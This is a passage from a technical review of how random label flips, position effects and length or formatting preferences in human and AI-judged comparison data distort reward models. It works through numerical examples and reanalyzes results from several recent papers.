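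The comparison of 0.16 with 0.39 mixes a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, with a Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks. The Pearson correlation at 50 percent flips is 0.15, about the same as in the clean model. Wu attributes this to the compression of the scores, but shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change a Pearson correlation, so either the relation is curved or a few extreme values distort the correlation. A Spearman correlation of 0.39 is also far from an ordering by length, since it means that the longer of two randomly chosen replies scores higher about 63 percent of the time.

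The rise from 0.16 to 0.29 still needs an explanation. Coin-toss labels cannot favor length on average, because any set of them is as likely as the set with every label reversed, which would produce the opposite preference. With unlimited data, partial noise should not increase the relative importance of length either, because the factor 1 − 2s shrinks the weight on length and all other weights in the same proportion, at least for small gaps.

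With finite data, random label flips can make a preference already present in the clean labels more prominent by hiding rarer signals. Suppose the original labels favor the longer reply in 55 percent of pairs that differ in length, and the accurate reply in 55 percent of pairs where only one reply contains a certain kind of factual error. Nearly all of the 160,800 pairs differ in length, but perhaps only 1,000 differ in this kind of error. In the clean data, the accurate replies' lead is about 3.2 times the size of a typical chance fluctuation. Flipping 30 percent of the labels reduces that to 1.3, so the model may well miss the effect. The longer replies' lead is still 16 times the size of a chance fluctuation, so length explains more of the signal that remains.

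Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, prove a related result for linear classifiers with enough parameters to memorize their training labels. The classifier can use a feature that always predicts the clean label, or an easier shortcut that predicts it in a share γ of cases. With a fraction η of labels flipped, a classifier that uses the reliable feature has to memorize only the flipped labels. One that uses the shortcut also has to memorize the exceptions to it, although some flipped labels now happen to fit the shortcut. Across n examples, the difference comes to

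extra labels to memorize = n × (1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

If the shortcut works for 99 percent of 1,000 examples, a classifier that uses it must memorize 10 extra labels without noise and 5 with 25 percent of labels flipped. Training favors the classifier with smaller weights, so noise makes the model more likely to learn the shortcut. More data makes this less likely, because the number of exceptions grows with the number of examples.

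In simulations with these numbers, label noise raised the error rate on the exceptions much more than on the other examples, and adding data reduced both. The theorem assumes that the shortcut already agrees with more than half of the labels, so noise amplifies an existing correlation rather than creating one. It may not apply directly to Wu's models, which were trained on each pair only once and had less opportunity to memorize. The evidence from real images is mixed. When Qiao and Low flipped 10 percent of the labels on bird photos, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell from 86.7 to 61.4 percent. But training methods that had resisted noise in a synthetic test did no better than ordinary training on real images, and Qiao and Low suspect this mechanism matters less in practice.

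Wu's result might also arise because the correlation pools replies to different prompts. The training loss compares only replies to the same prompt, so the labels do not determine whether replies to one prompt score higher overall than replies to another. As noise shrinks the score differences within prompts, these arbitrary differences between prompts make up more of the total variation. If the prompts with higher scores also happen to have longer replies, the pooled correlation rises even though the model does not favor the longer reply to a given prompt any more strongly.

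Wu also found that the model trained on coin tosses agreed with the clean model on 56.3 percent of test pairs, more than the 50 percent expected by chance, so the two share some preference within prompts. But if that preference were for length, selecting replies with the coin-toss model should have raised their scores under the clean model at least a little, and it did not.

Further experiments could separate the explanations:

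- Correlating score differences with length differences within each pair would remove the differences between prompts.
- Training on about 26,000 clean pairs would show whether 30 percent flips do anything that a smaller dataset does not.
- Repeating the 50 percent condition many times would show whether the preference has a stable direction. If chance creates it, about half of the models should favor shorter replies. If nearly all favor longer ones, the preference must come from the pretrained model or the training procedure, since the labels contain none.
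- Balancing the clean labels so that longer and shorter replies win equally often, and then adding flips, would show whether the original labels were the source.

### Reversals that follow a pattern

People and AI judges are more likely to waver on close comparisons than on clear ones. Wu therefore also tested reversing only the labels of the 30 percent of pairs with the lowest margins, or only those of the 30 percent with the highest. Reversing the low-margin pairs nearly eliminated the reward margin in both models and made DeBERTa disagree with its clean version on 40 percent of test pairs. Reversing the high-margin pairs led to 23 percent disagreement, close to the 20.4 percent from random flips at the same rate.

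Wu reversed every label in the selected group, so the experiment does not show that random order bias is especially harmful for near-ties. If the better response in a close pair had won 62 percent of the original labels, it would win 38 percent after the reversal, and the labels would consistently favor the worse response. When the order is random, a judge with an order bias of 1 still favors the better response in 60 percent of labels for a pair with a true gap of 0.5.

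It is also unclear why the low-margin reversals did more damage. In a reward model with a single feature, pairs that differ widely affect the learned weight more than close pairs do. If the differences followed a bell curve and the original labels were always right, reversing the widest 30 percent would turn the weight negative, while reversing the narrowest 30 percent would leave it positive. Wu found the opposite pattern. The outcome may depend on how the margins were computed and on whether the model could distinguish the two groups by their text.

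Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) directly compared random and patterned label errors in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with labels flipped either at random or on pairs chosen by length to make the labels favor shorter replies. They used plain DPO and Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels. The table shows accuracy on test pairs, in percent.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, flips by length |
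|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

With plain DPO, flipping 10 percent of labels by length did more damage than flipping 40 percent at random. The numbers do not fall steadily, so small differences between rows probably mean little, but the gap between the two kinds of flips is large at every rate. Dr. DPO helped against random flips. Against flips by length, it helped only at the lowest rate, and at 40 percent it ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly. These results limit Gao and colleagues' conclusion, because the type of error matters a great deal once the errors follow a response feature.

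### What "noise is harmless" can mean

With unlimited data, random noise leaves the ranking of responses intact. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a version of this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* for labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. In their proof, they compare every pair in a set of m responses once and score each response by its share of wins. Each share averages m − 1 noisy labels, so as m grows, the expected quality of the top-scoring response approaches that of the best response.

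Aouad and colleagues also tested how quickly this happens with real models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 response pairs, then trained smaller reward models on the labels. In one version, the response with the higher reward always won. In the other, they drew each label at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6 percent of the labels differed from the first version. They then used the smaller models for best-of-N selection and measured the largest improvement according to the 70-billion-parameter model.

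In both versions, the improvement grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The fit was somewhat looser with noise (R² of about 0.95 to 0.96, compared with 0.99 without it). Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need larger samples before the errors average out. In their experiment, unlike in the proof, each response appeared in only one comparison, so errors could average out only through features that responses share.

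When improvement grows this slowly, losing information matters less. If noise had the same effect as discarding 90 percent of 300,000 comparisons, it would undo about a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. But a good fit to the curve shows only that the trend has the same shape. The improvement at any given M could still be smaller with noise.

This noise is also milder than uniform flips at the same rate. Bradley–Terry labels disagree with the true order mostly in near-ties, and a reward model fitted to enough of them recovers the true reward gaps. Flipping 33.6 percent of labels uniformly would shrink each small gap to about a third of its true size.

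Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for graded labels in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better) and corrupted the labels in two ways. Shift noise moved a label one level up or down with equal probability, and random noise replaced it with any of the seven levels. The table gives average scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models on which guessing scores about 0.5. Without added noise, the score was 0.843.

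| Labels corrupted | Shift noise | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Shifting every label by one level did no measurable harm. Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise systematic, but it is symmetric, and a one-level shift can never turn a preference for one response into a preference for the other. A judge who always shifted labels toward the first response would instead introduce order bias. Random replacement does reverse some preferences, but replacing 75 percent of labels makes at most 32 percent of all labels favor the wrong response, because many of the random labels favor the right response or indicate a tie.

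In a finite dataset, the share of wrong labels is by itself a poor measure of the harm they do. If the errors are unrelated to any response feature, the developer can compensate by collecting more labels, about 6 times as many when 30 percent are flipped uniformly at random. Without those extra labels, the reward model can still rank most pairs correctly but fail to learn preferences that appear in only a small part of the data.

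## Position effects that random order does not cancel

Collecting more labels makes up for order bias only if the bias favors no kind of response. Randomizing the order of each pair usually ensures this, but some datasets use a fixed order, and even randomizing does not cancel every effect of position.

### When one source usually comes first

Suppose a developer compares answers from two language models, X and Y, and X's answer comes first in a share λ of the pairs. A judge with order bias b then prefers X's answer in this share of labels:

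λ × σ(Δ + b) + (1 − λ) × σ(Δ − b)

If X always comes first, the log-odds are Δ + b, so the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with a bonus of b for X. The table shows the results at b = 1 when the two answers are equally good. The last column gives the factor by which the bonus multiplies the odds of X's answer at β = 0.1.

| Pairs with X first | Labels that favor X | Bonus for X | Effect on the odds at β = 0.1 |
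|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1× |
| 60% | 55% | 0.19 | 6× |
| 75% | 62% | 0.47 | 110× |
| 90% | 68% | 0.78 | 2,300× |
| 100% | 73% | 1.00 | 22,000× |

A reward model scores an answer's text without being told which model wrote it. It therefore learns to give the bonus to whatever features distinguish X's answers from Y's, such as their headings or stock phrases, and any other response with those features receives it too.

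### Separating order from quality

A developer who recorded the order can sometimes remove the bonus b, and Cai and colleagues prove when this is possible. The condition can be stated with a graph in which each response is a point and each comparison is an arrow from the response shown first to the one shown second. The total for a closed loop is the number of arrows followed forward minus the number followed backward. When the comparisons connect all the responses, unlimited labels determine b if and only if at least one loop has a nonzero total.

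A pair shown in both orders forms a loop of two arrows with a total of 2, so one such pair is enough to distinguish order bias from a difference in scores. If X's answers always come before Y's, and judges never compare two answers from the same model, every loop follows as many arrows forward as backward, so its total is zero. Adding b to the score of every X answer then explains the labels as well as order bias does.

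Each pair in a loop of three responses adds plus or minus 1 to the loop's total, and three such terms cannot sum to zero. A developer can therefore recover b without swapping any pair. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, the display is alphabetical and b is 1. The response listed first then wins 73 percent of the labels in every pair. No set of scores can produce these rates, because the three leads would have to be equal while A's lead over C was the sum of the other two. A fit that ignores order would still give A, B and C scores of about 1.37, 0.68 and 0.

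Most responses appear in only one comparison, so preference datasets contain few such loops, and the fit has to rely on features that responses share. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fit can separate b from the weights only if no weighted sum of the feature differences reproduces the order. This condition fails when X always comes first and some feature is present in all of X's answers and none of Y's. Cai and colleagues prove an equivalent condition for scores that lie in a known low-dimensional space.

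The DIAL method estimates each AI judge's order bias, b, and then calibrates the judges' scores to a small set of human labels. In simulations with ten items and four judges, one item of each pair came first 75 percent of the time. With 20,000 judgments, DIAL's typical error in b was 0.039, compared with 0.68 for methods that assume no order bias.

They also tested one-sided display on real judgments from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, a benchmark whose original display order was one-sided. For five order-sensitive judges, they kept every judgment in one order and discarded 95 percent of the swapped ones. In a harsher version, they added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90 percent of the time regardless of content. A pooled fit that ignored order predicted held-out human votes markedly worse under one-sided display, and worse still with the artificial judges. DIAL's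 predictions remained stable. On Chatbot Arena, they remained stable even when the share of swapped judgments fell to zero. The loop condition would allow this, since the data covered 189 of the 190 possible pairs of chatbots.

### A position gap with two explanations

Without swapped pairs, it can be hard to tell whether one slot wins more often because of the judges or because of the responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare the two responses to each prompt. Response 2 won 41.6 percent of the comparisons and Response 1 won 36.5 percent, while the rest averaged out to no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the 5.1-point gap may have arisen because stronger models wrote more of the second responses or because annotators favored the response they read last.

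The annotators also rated each response for helpfulness, and Response 2 got the higher rating in 39.3 percent of tasks, against 33.9 percent for Response 1. This seems to favor the first explanation, but the annotators saw both responses when rating them, so order may have influenced the ratings too.

The preference strengths weakly suggest an order effect instead. Slight preferences favored Response 2 by 18.5 to 14.8 percent, which accounts for most of the gap, while stronger preferences split almost evenly, 23.1 to 21.7 percent. If stronger models had written more of the second responses, one would expect Response 2's lead to be at least as disproportionate among strong preferences as among slight ones. An order effect that mainly affects close decisions would produce this pattern.

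The right correction depends on what caused the gap. If order bias explains all of it and the slots were random with respect to source, the gap is harmless. Treating every decided pair as a tie gives a bias of only 0.13 toward the second slot, which shrinks small reward gaps by less than 1 percent. The true bias would be somewhat larger. If stronger models filled the second slot, forcing an even split would penalize better responses. If both explanations are true, the labels exaggerate the stronger models' lead. Labeling a sample of the pairs in both orders would show which case applies.

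Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score 1,000 pairs of writing samples, with each pair shown in both orders. It gave the first response the higher score about 60 percent of the time. Differences in quality cannot explain this, because each response appeared once in each position.

The paper's own judge was trained on only the 500 pairs for which Claude agreed with the known preference in both orders. This filter balances the slots but also favors clear-cut pairs. If a judge has an order bias of 1 and its two verdicts are independent, the filter keeps 20 percent of ties and 86 percent of pairs with a true gap of 3.

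Jia and colleagues also corrected for chance imbalances within each training batch. If 60 of 100 verdicts favor the first response, they weight correct verdicts for the first response by 0.8 and correct verdicts for the second by 1.2.

### When the slot helps some responses more than others

Perfectly balanced order still leaves a bias if some responses benefit more from a position than others. Suppose A and B are equally good, A gains 1.0 in log-odds from going first, B gains only 0.4, and neither is affected by going second. A then wins 73.1 percent of labels when it comes first and 40.1 percent when it comes second. The average is 56.6 percent, which gives a fitted reward gap of 0.27 in A's favor. At β = 0.1, that gap makes A about 14 times as likely as B. Even if A were worse than B by 0.2 in log-odds, it would still win 52 percent of labels.

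Writing g for a response's gain from going first, the two orders give

log-odds of preferring A = Δ + g(A) when A comes first

log-odds of preferring A = Δ − g(B) when A comes second

The log-odds for the two orders average to Δ + (g(A) − g(B))/2, so each response receives a bonus of half its own gain. The average of the two gains acts as ordinary order bias, which flattens the fitted gap from 0.30 to 0.27. If g depends on a feature of the responses, the learned reward shifts with that feature. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities recovers the true gap when the bias is constant, but here it only removes the flattening and leaves the full gap of 0.30.

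This counts as a bias under the example's assumption that judges assess a response correctly when it comes second. If they instead overrate A by 0.5 when it comes first and underrate it by 0.5 when it comes second, and do the same to B by 0.2, the effects cancel under random order. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether there is a bias, because the original example produces the same labels as a pair in which A is truly better by 0.3 and the order bias is 0.7. Telling these cases apart requires another measure of quality, such as ratings of each response on its own.

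Position effects do seem to vary between comparisons. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa et al., 2026) cites *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma et al., 2025) as finding that the quality gap between two responses significantly affects position bias, but the difference in their lengths does not. Neither finding is much evidence about reward shifts. Even a constant position effect b changes a judge's choice less often when the quality gap is large, so the first finding does not show that b varies. If longer responses gained more from going first, sensitivity to order would depend on the sum of the two responses' gains, and so on their total length, which a test based on the difference in length could miss.

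Balanced order cancels an order effect that varies between pairs, as long as the effect within each pair helps either response by the same amount when it comes first. Cai and colleagues simulated such variation with one item first 75 percent of the time, and fitted a single b per judge. When the standard deviation of the order effect across pairs rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores fell from about 0.97 to 0.93, still above the 0.89 from human labels alone. But they drew the variation at random, so it favored no feature of the items.

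### Rank reversals from the order of score options

Having the judge score each response separately avoids the effects of pair order. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared this with asking for a preference in both orders and averaging the accuracy. Separate scores agreed better with human labels for all ten AI judges tested. On a harmlessness dataset, Llama-3.1-405B agreed with people 81.6 percent of the time with separate scores and 60.3 percent with direct preferences. Other differences between the two methods may account for much of this gap.

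Order can also affect judges that score each response separately. Such a judge reads a rubric that lists a description for each score, for example from 1 to 5, and the order of the list can influence which score it picks. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested six open-weight judges with ten orderings of the list, in which each score appeared equally often in every position. A judge without position bias would pick each position 20 percent of the time. On a set of article summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral.

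Position bias can change rankings even when the judge scores every response on the same list from 1 to 5, because the bias may not raise all scores equally. It has the most effect when the judge is undecided between two scores. A judge that favors the end of the list may raise a response from 4 to 5 if it was undecided between them, but leave a clear 4 unchanged.

Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate responses per prompt in two ways, by the average score over the ten orderings and by the average of ten scores in the standard order. The two rankings had different top candidates on 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. The layout of the rubric would therefore often change which response a developer selects when training on such rankings or using them for best-of-N.

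Position bias probably does not explain all of these reversals. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no average bias, yet its top choice changed on 21 to 38 percent of prompts. At the default temperature of zero, repeated readings in one order give nearly the same whole-number score, so candidates can easily tie for first place. Averaging over ten orderings breaks many of those ties. Comparing two sets of random orderings would show how many reversals occur without any systematic difference in layout.

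Random orderings worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, using three orderings improved agreement with people about two-thirds as much as using ten. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

### Sparse and uneven comparisons

A constant order bias can still produce a wrong ranking when a fair coin sets the order, because flattening shrinks the measured gap more over a chain of comparisons than in a direct one. Suppose the bias b is 1 and judges compare A with C directly, at a true gap of 3.0. They compare B with C only through two intermediate responses, in steps of 1.03, 1.03 and 1.04, for a true gap of 3.1. The learned reward then ranks A above B, although B is better by 0.1.

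The fitted leads over C are 2.61 for A and 2.49 for B. A therefore ranks first, although B is better and no feature of either response influenced the judges. With b = 0.5, the fitted leads would be 2.89 for A and 2.93 for B, which is the correct order.

Direct comparisons between A and B counteract the reversal. Since the fit gives more weight to more common pairs, correcting the order takes about a fifth as many A–B comparisons as there are for each of the other pairs. Including b in the fit also solves the problem, because the recovered steps then add up to 3.1.

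Real comparison data can be very uneven. In the Chatbot Arena data that Cai and colleagues used, the number of judgments per judge and pair of chatbots ranged from 1 to 381. If the imbalance depends on the source of the answers, it can also shift the reward. For example, if a developer compares one model's answers mainly with a weak baseline and another's mainly with close rivals, the second model's advantages will shrink by a larger fraction.

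### Do lopsided errors reduce to random flips?

Random flips are easier to analyze than errors that favor one side. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, argue that the second kind reduces to the first. In their model, noise reverses a win for the first-listed response with probability ε₁ and a win for the second-listed response with probability ε₂, both below 0.5. The loss of a reward model depends on which response won and not on how the dataset lists them, so one can swap the listing of a random half of the pairs without changing the loss. They conclude that the noise is then equivalent to random flips at the rate

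(share of true first-slot wins × ε₁) + (share of true second-slot wins × ε₂)

This is correct if the original order was random, because each response then faces both error rates equally often, but not if the order depended on the source of each response. The proof gives only the average flip rate over all pairs. Within a given pair, the errors may still favor the same response, and swapping the listed order after labeling does not change that.

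For example, suppose people prefer GPT-3.5's answer to GPT-4's 60 percent of the time. The dataset always lists GPT-4's answer first, and the annotator reverses 40 percent of the preferences for GPT-3.5's answer but none of those for GPT-4's. Both error rates are within the allowed range. The formula gives a flip rate of 24 percent. If every label were equally likely to be flipped, GPT-4's answer would win 45 percent of labels and correctly rank second, but here it wins 64 percent. The labels would favor the wrong answer whenever GPT-4's came first in more than 65 percent of comparisons. A language model that started out equally likely to give either answer, trained on these labels with β = 0.1, would end up giving the less preferred one more than 99 percent of the time.

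Nishimori and colleagues motivate their theorem with a more extreme case, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 regardless of quality. This gives error rates of 0 and 1, and the theorem doesn't cover an error rate of 1. If the order is random, the example doesn't fit the noise model, because the errors depend on which model wrote the response and not on its slot. The labels are wrong in every pair where GPT-3.5 did better, and nothing in them distinguishes those pairs from the rest. The formula would also make this problem look mild, because it gives a flip rate of only 20 percent if GPT-4's answer is truly better in 80 percent of pairs.

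For noise that really is symmetric, they recommend losses for which loss(z) + loss(−z) is constant, where z is the fitted lead of the response that won. The sigmoid loss, σ(−z), has this property, but the usual logistic loss does not. With flip rate ε, the average loss on noisy labels is then

(1 − 2ε) × (average loss on clean labels) + constant

so the same reward minimizes both. They combine this with two further results. Minimizing the loss yields a reward that ranks responses correctly, and optimizing a correctly ranked reward improves the policy.

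Under mild conditions, training on a flattened reward still raises the average true reward if the learned reward ranks responses in the right order. The gain equals the covariance, under the starting policy, between the true reward and the factor by which training changes each response's probability. When the order is right, better responses get larger factors, so the covariance is positive. This does not establish how large the gain is.

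The result about ranking is too broad. It covers a wide class of losses, including the logistic loss, and assumes unlimited data, a positive chance of comparing every pair, and a majority that favors the better response in each pair. Xing's three responses meet these conditions, but the logistic fit ranks B above A even though 60 percent of judges correctly prefer A. The proof relies on a property of classifiers that can treat each pair separately, whereas a reward model must derive all its predictions from one set of scores.

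The sigmoid loss ranks Xing's responses correctly. It levels off for large score differences, so widely spaced scores can match the majority preference in every pair at once. As Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge, this sacrifices information about the size of the reward gaps. The sigmoid loss would not fix the sparse example, because judges never compared A with B.

Their experiments support using these losses against random flips. They trained models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to pick the larger digit. With 40 percent of labels flipped, accuracy was 68.8 percent with the sigmoid loss and 58.3 percent with the logistic loss. They also trained a language model on 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, again with 40 percent of labels flipped. Its win rate against reference answers was 60.7 percent with the sigmoid loss and 55.5 percent with DPO, which uses the logistic loss. But all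 the flips were symmetric, so the experiments did not test the reduction from lopsided errors.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators mislabel similar responses more often than clearly different ones, but their model does not allow for this. Order bias also causes more errors when responses are similar. An identity that Cai and colleagues derive implies that, under random order, a judge with b = 1 produces the same labels as an unbiased judge whose labels flip 10.7 percent of the time for ties, 5.1 percent at a true gap of 2 and 0.9 percent at a true gap of 4.

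Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary in their method, FA-DPO. If p is the true probability of a preference and ε(pair) is the flip rate for that pair, the labels show the preference with probability

(1 − ε(pair)) × p + ε(pair) × (1 − p)

A small logistic regression predicts ε from the average length of the two responses, their average probability and implicit reward under the language model, and the absolute difference in each. Swapping the order of the responses changes none of these quantities.

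Such flips preserve the majority in every pair as long as ε stays below 0.5, but they shrink it more in some pairs than in others. If annotators flip the labels on 10 percent of short pairs and 40 percent of long ones, the same 80 percent majority appears as 74 percent in short pairs and 56 percent in long ones. The fitted reward gaps would be 1.05 and 0.24 instead of 1.39. A response compared mostly in long pairs could then rank below a worse response compared mostly in short pairs.

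If ε is known, FA-DPO recovers the preferences that clean labels would give. Estimating ε is harder because a label share of 56 percent could come from a large gap with many flips or a small gap with none. Xu, Ye and colleagues alternate between updating the flip model and the language model. Their convergence theorem for the flip model assumes that the language model already predicts the clean preferences correctly.

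FA-DPO also cannot represent the annotator who always favors GPT-4. That annotator reverses a label only when GPT-3.5 gave the better answer, but FA-DPO assigns each pair the same flip rate whichever response was better. Modeling this annotator would require an error rate that depends on which response has the favored feature, and the labels alone are not enough to tell such errors from a real preference for that feature.

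## Preference for the longer response

Many judges give the longer of two responses some credit for its length. Randomizing the order of the responses cannot cancel this effect, because a response is equally long in both positions. Random order also cannot cancel the errors of an annotator who always favors GPT-4, because those errors favor GPT-4's answer in either position.

### How a length bonus reverses a ranking

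Suppose judges weigh the true gap and the difference in length:

log-odds of preferring A to B = Δ + γ × (length of A − length of B)

Since Δ is the quality of A minus the quality of B, the terms can be regrouped by response:

log-odds = (quality of A + γ × length of A) − (quality of B + γ × length of B)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward = quality + γ × length, a special case of Xing's result for bonuses. With enough labels, a reward model that can detect length will learn exactly this sum.

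Let γ be 0.3 per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Response | Quality | Length in tokens | Length bonus | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 200 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 400 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A's true score is 0.4 higher than B's, so an unbiased judge would prefer A 60 percent of the time. These judges prefer B 55 percent of the time, so the fitted reward is 0.2 higher for B. If both responses start equally likely, training on the fitted reward at β = 0.1 makes B 7.4 times as likely as A. Training on the true scores would have made A 55 times as likely as B.

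### Why the usual checks miss it

Suppose the judge also has an order bias of 1 in log-odds. A then wins 69 percent of labels when it comes first (log-odds of 0.8) and 23 percent when it comes second (log-odds of −1.2). Averaging the two log-odds removes the order bias and leaves −0.2, so B still ranks first.

Collecting more labels makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With 100 labels on this pair, the majority correctly favors A by chance about one time in seven, but with 1,000 labels that happens less than one time in a thousand.

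Checking the model's fit doesn't reveal the bias either, because the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Accuracy on held-out labels is misleading because those labels contain the same bonus. On this pair, a reward model that had learned the true quality would match only 45 percent of the labels, while the biased model would match 55 percent.

### When the effect of length is not linear

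The same derivation works for any bonus that depends only on a response's own length. If each doubling of length adds 0.6, the reward is quality plus 0.6 × log₂(length). B still overtakes A because it is twice as long. But going from 400 to 800 tokens now adds 0.6 instead of 1.2, so the incentive to write more weakens as responses grow. If judges lose patience beyond some length, the bonus peaks at that length.

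If the length effect depends on the difference in length but is not proportional to it, the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits exactly. Suppose the bonus for the longer response is 0.6 × tanh(difference/200), which levels off at 0.6. Among three equally good responses of 200, 400 and 600 tokens, each leads the next shorter one by 0.46, but the longest leads the shortest by only 0.58, less than the 0.91 sum of the two smaller leads. If each pair is equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 0.35 apart. The reward model still gives longer responses higher scores, but it understates the small leads and overstates the large one.

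A goodness-of-fit test could in principle detect this pattern, but it would need the same responses to appear in several comparisons, which rarely happens in preference datasets.

If the judges' length bonus levels off at 0.6, it can't reverse a direct comparison in which the true gap is larger than 0.6. The reward model's bonus may not level off. If the model learns a constant weight per token from moderate differences in length, it will keep adding reward for responses far longer than any in the training data.

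### How often the longer response wins

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected responses in four datasets. One of them, AlpacaEval, is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model.

| Dataset | Judge | Average words, preferred / rejected | Responses with bold text, preferred / rejected | Responses with lists, preferred / rejected |
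|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 2.4% / 1.7% | 15.0% / 10.8% |

The preferred responses were longer on average in every dataset, by 13 to 36 percent. The gap was smallest in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4 rated qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness there instead of giving a single overall preference. These averages do not isolate the effect of length, since stronger chatbots may also write longer answers.

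In the more recent *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), the longer answer won 53.7 percent of 149,290 pairwise comparisons, which is much closer to an even split. The comparisons were derived from rankings by GPT-5.2. For each of 3,000 questions, it ranked the answers of five versions of Llama-3.1-8B five times, with the answers presented in random order. Because an AI judge was evaluating finished models, these results are weak evidence about human training labels.

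A win rate of 53.7 percent corresponds to log-odds of 0.15, but that number isn't γ because it also depends on how much the answers differed in length and on whether the longer ones were better. If the longer answers were worse by 0.45 on average and the judge gave them a bonus of 0.6, they would still win about 53.7 percent of the time. Sana and colleagues reasonably conclude that a mild preference for length does not explain their ranking of the five models. But even a small bonus can be harmful, since a reward bonus of 0.15 multiplies a response's odds by 4.5 at β = 0.1.

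### Does comparing side by side make it worse?

A judge that sees two responses together may notice differences in tone and length that it would overlook if it scored each response alone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) with four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families. They first recorded which of two MT-Bench responses each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any errors unchanged.

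The rewrite reversed the judges' preference in about 35 percent of cases when they compared the responses directly, and in about 9 percent when they scored each response separately from 1 to 7. Order bias is an unlikely explanation, because the judges saw each pair in both orders.

The 35 percent does not isolate the effect of verbosity or assertiveness, because any polished rewrite might reverse some close decisions. Tripathi and colleagues did not test a neutral rewrite as a control, and the three styles produced almost identical rates, between 34.9 and 35.5 percent. The contrast between 35 and 9 percent is more informative because both protocols used the same rewrites.

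The coarseness of a seven-point scale could explain part of that contrast. A slight preference for assertive prose decides a forced choice but doesn't show if both responses get a 6. In a second dataset, of 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, responses that followed the rules equally well received identical scores 85 to 93 percent of the time. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of cases, even though they were told to consider only the formatting rules and ignore length.

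Another test on the same prompts suggests that coarse scores are not the whole explanation. Tripathi and colleagues made responses that broke one, two or all three formatting rules and rewrote them to sound more assertive. In direct comparisons, the two larger judges then picked the rule-following response much less often, especially when the other response broke only one or two rules. When they scored each response separately, their scores ranked the responses about as accurately as before. If assertiveness had outweighed a broken rule equally under both protocols, the coarse scores would have been tied or in the wrong order. The judges seem to have given style more weight relative to the rules when they compared responses side by side.

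The experiments included no human judges, but their results fit the finding of He and colleagues that separate scores agreed better with human labels than direct AI preferences did.

### Length and format in reward models

To test whether reward models favor formatting for its own sake, Zhang and colleagues removed one type of formatting at a time from responses without changing the content. They made 200 pairs of formatted and unformatted responses for each type. An unbiased model should prefer the formatted version about half the time. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a Bradley–Terry reward model, preferred bold text in 95.5 percent of pairs and lists in 68.5 percent. OffsetBias, a version of that model trained further against several other biases, preferred bold text less often (77.5 percent) but lists more often (84 percent).

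Newer reward models can have the opposite problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on grade-school math. For each question they generated a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. They also had a language model expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the short and long correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

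All five models failed this test. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, performed at chance when comparing a short correct answer with a wrong one, but usually preferred a long correct answer to a wrong one. Several newer models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, were less accurate when the correct answer was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

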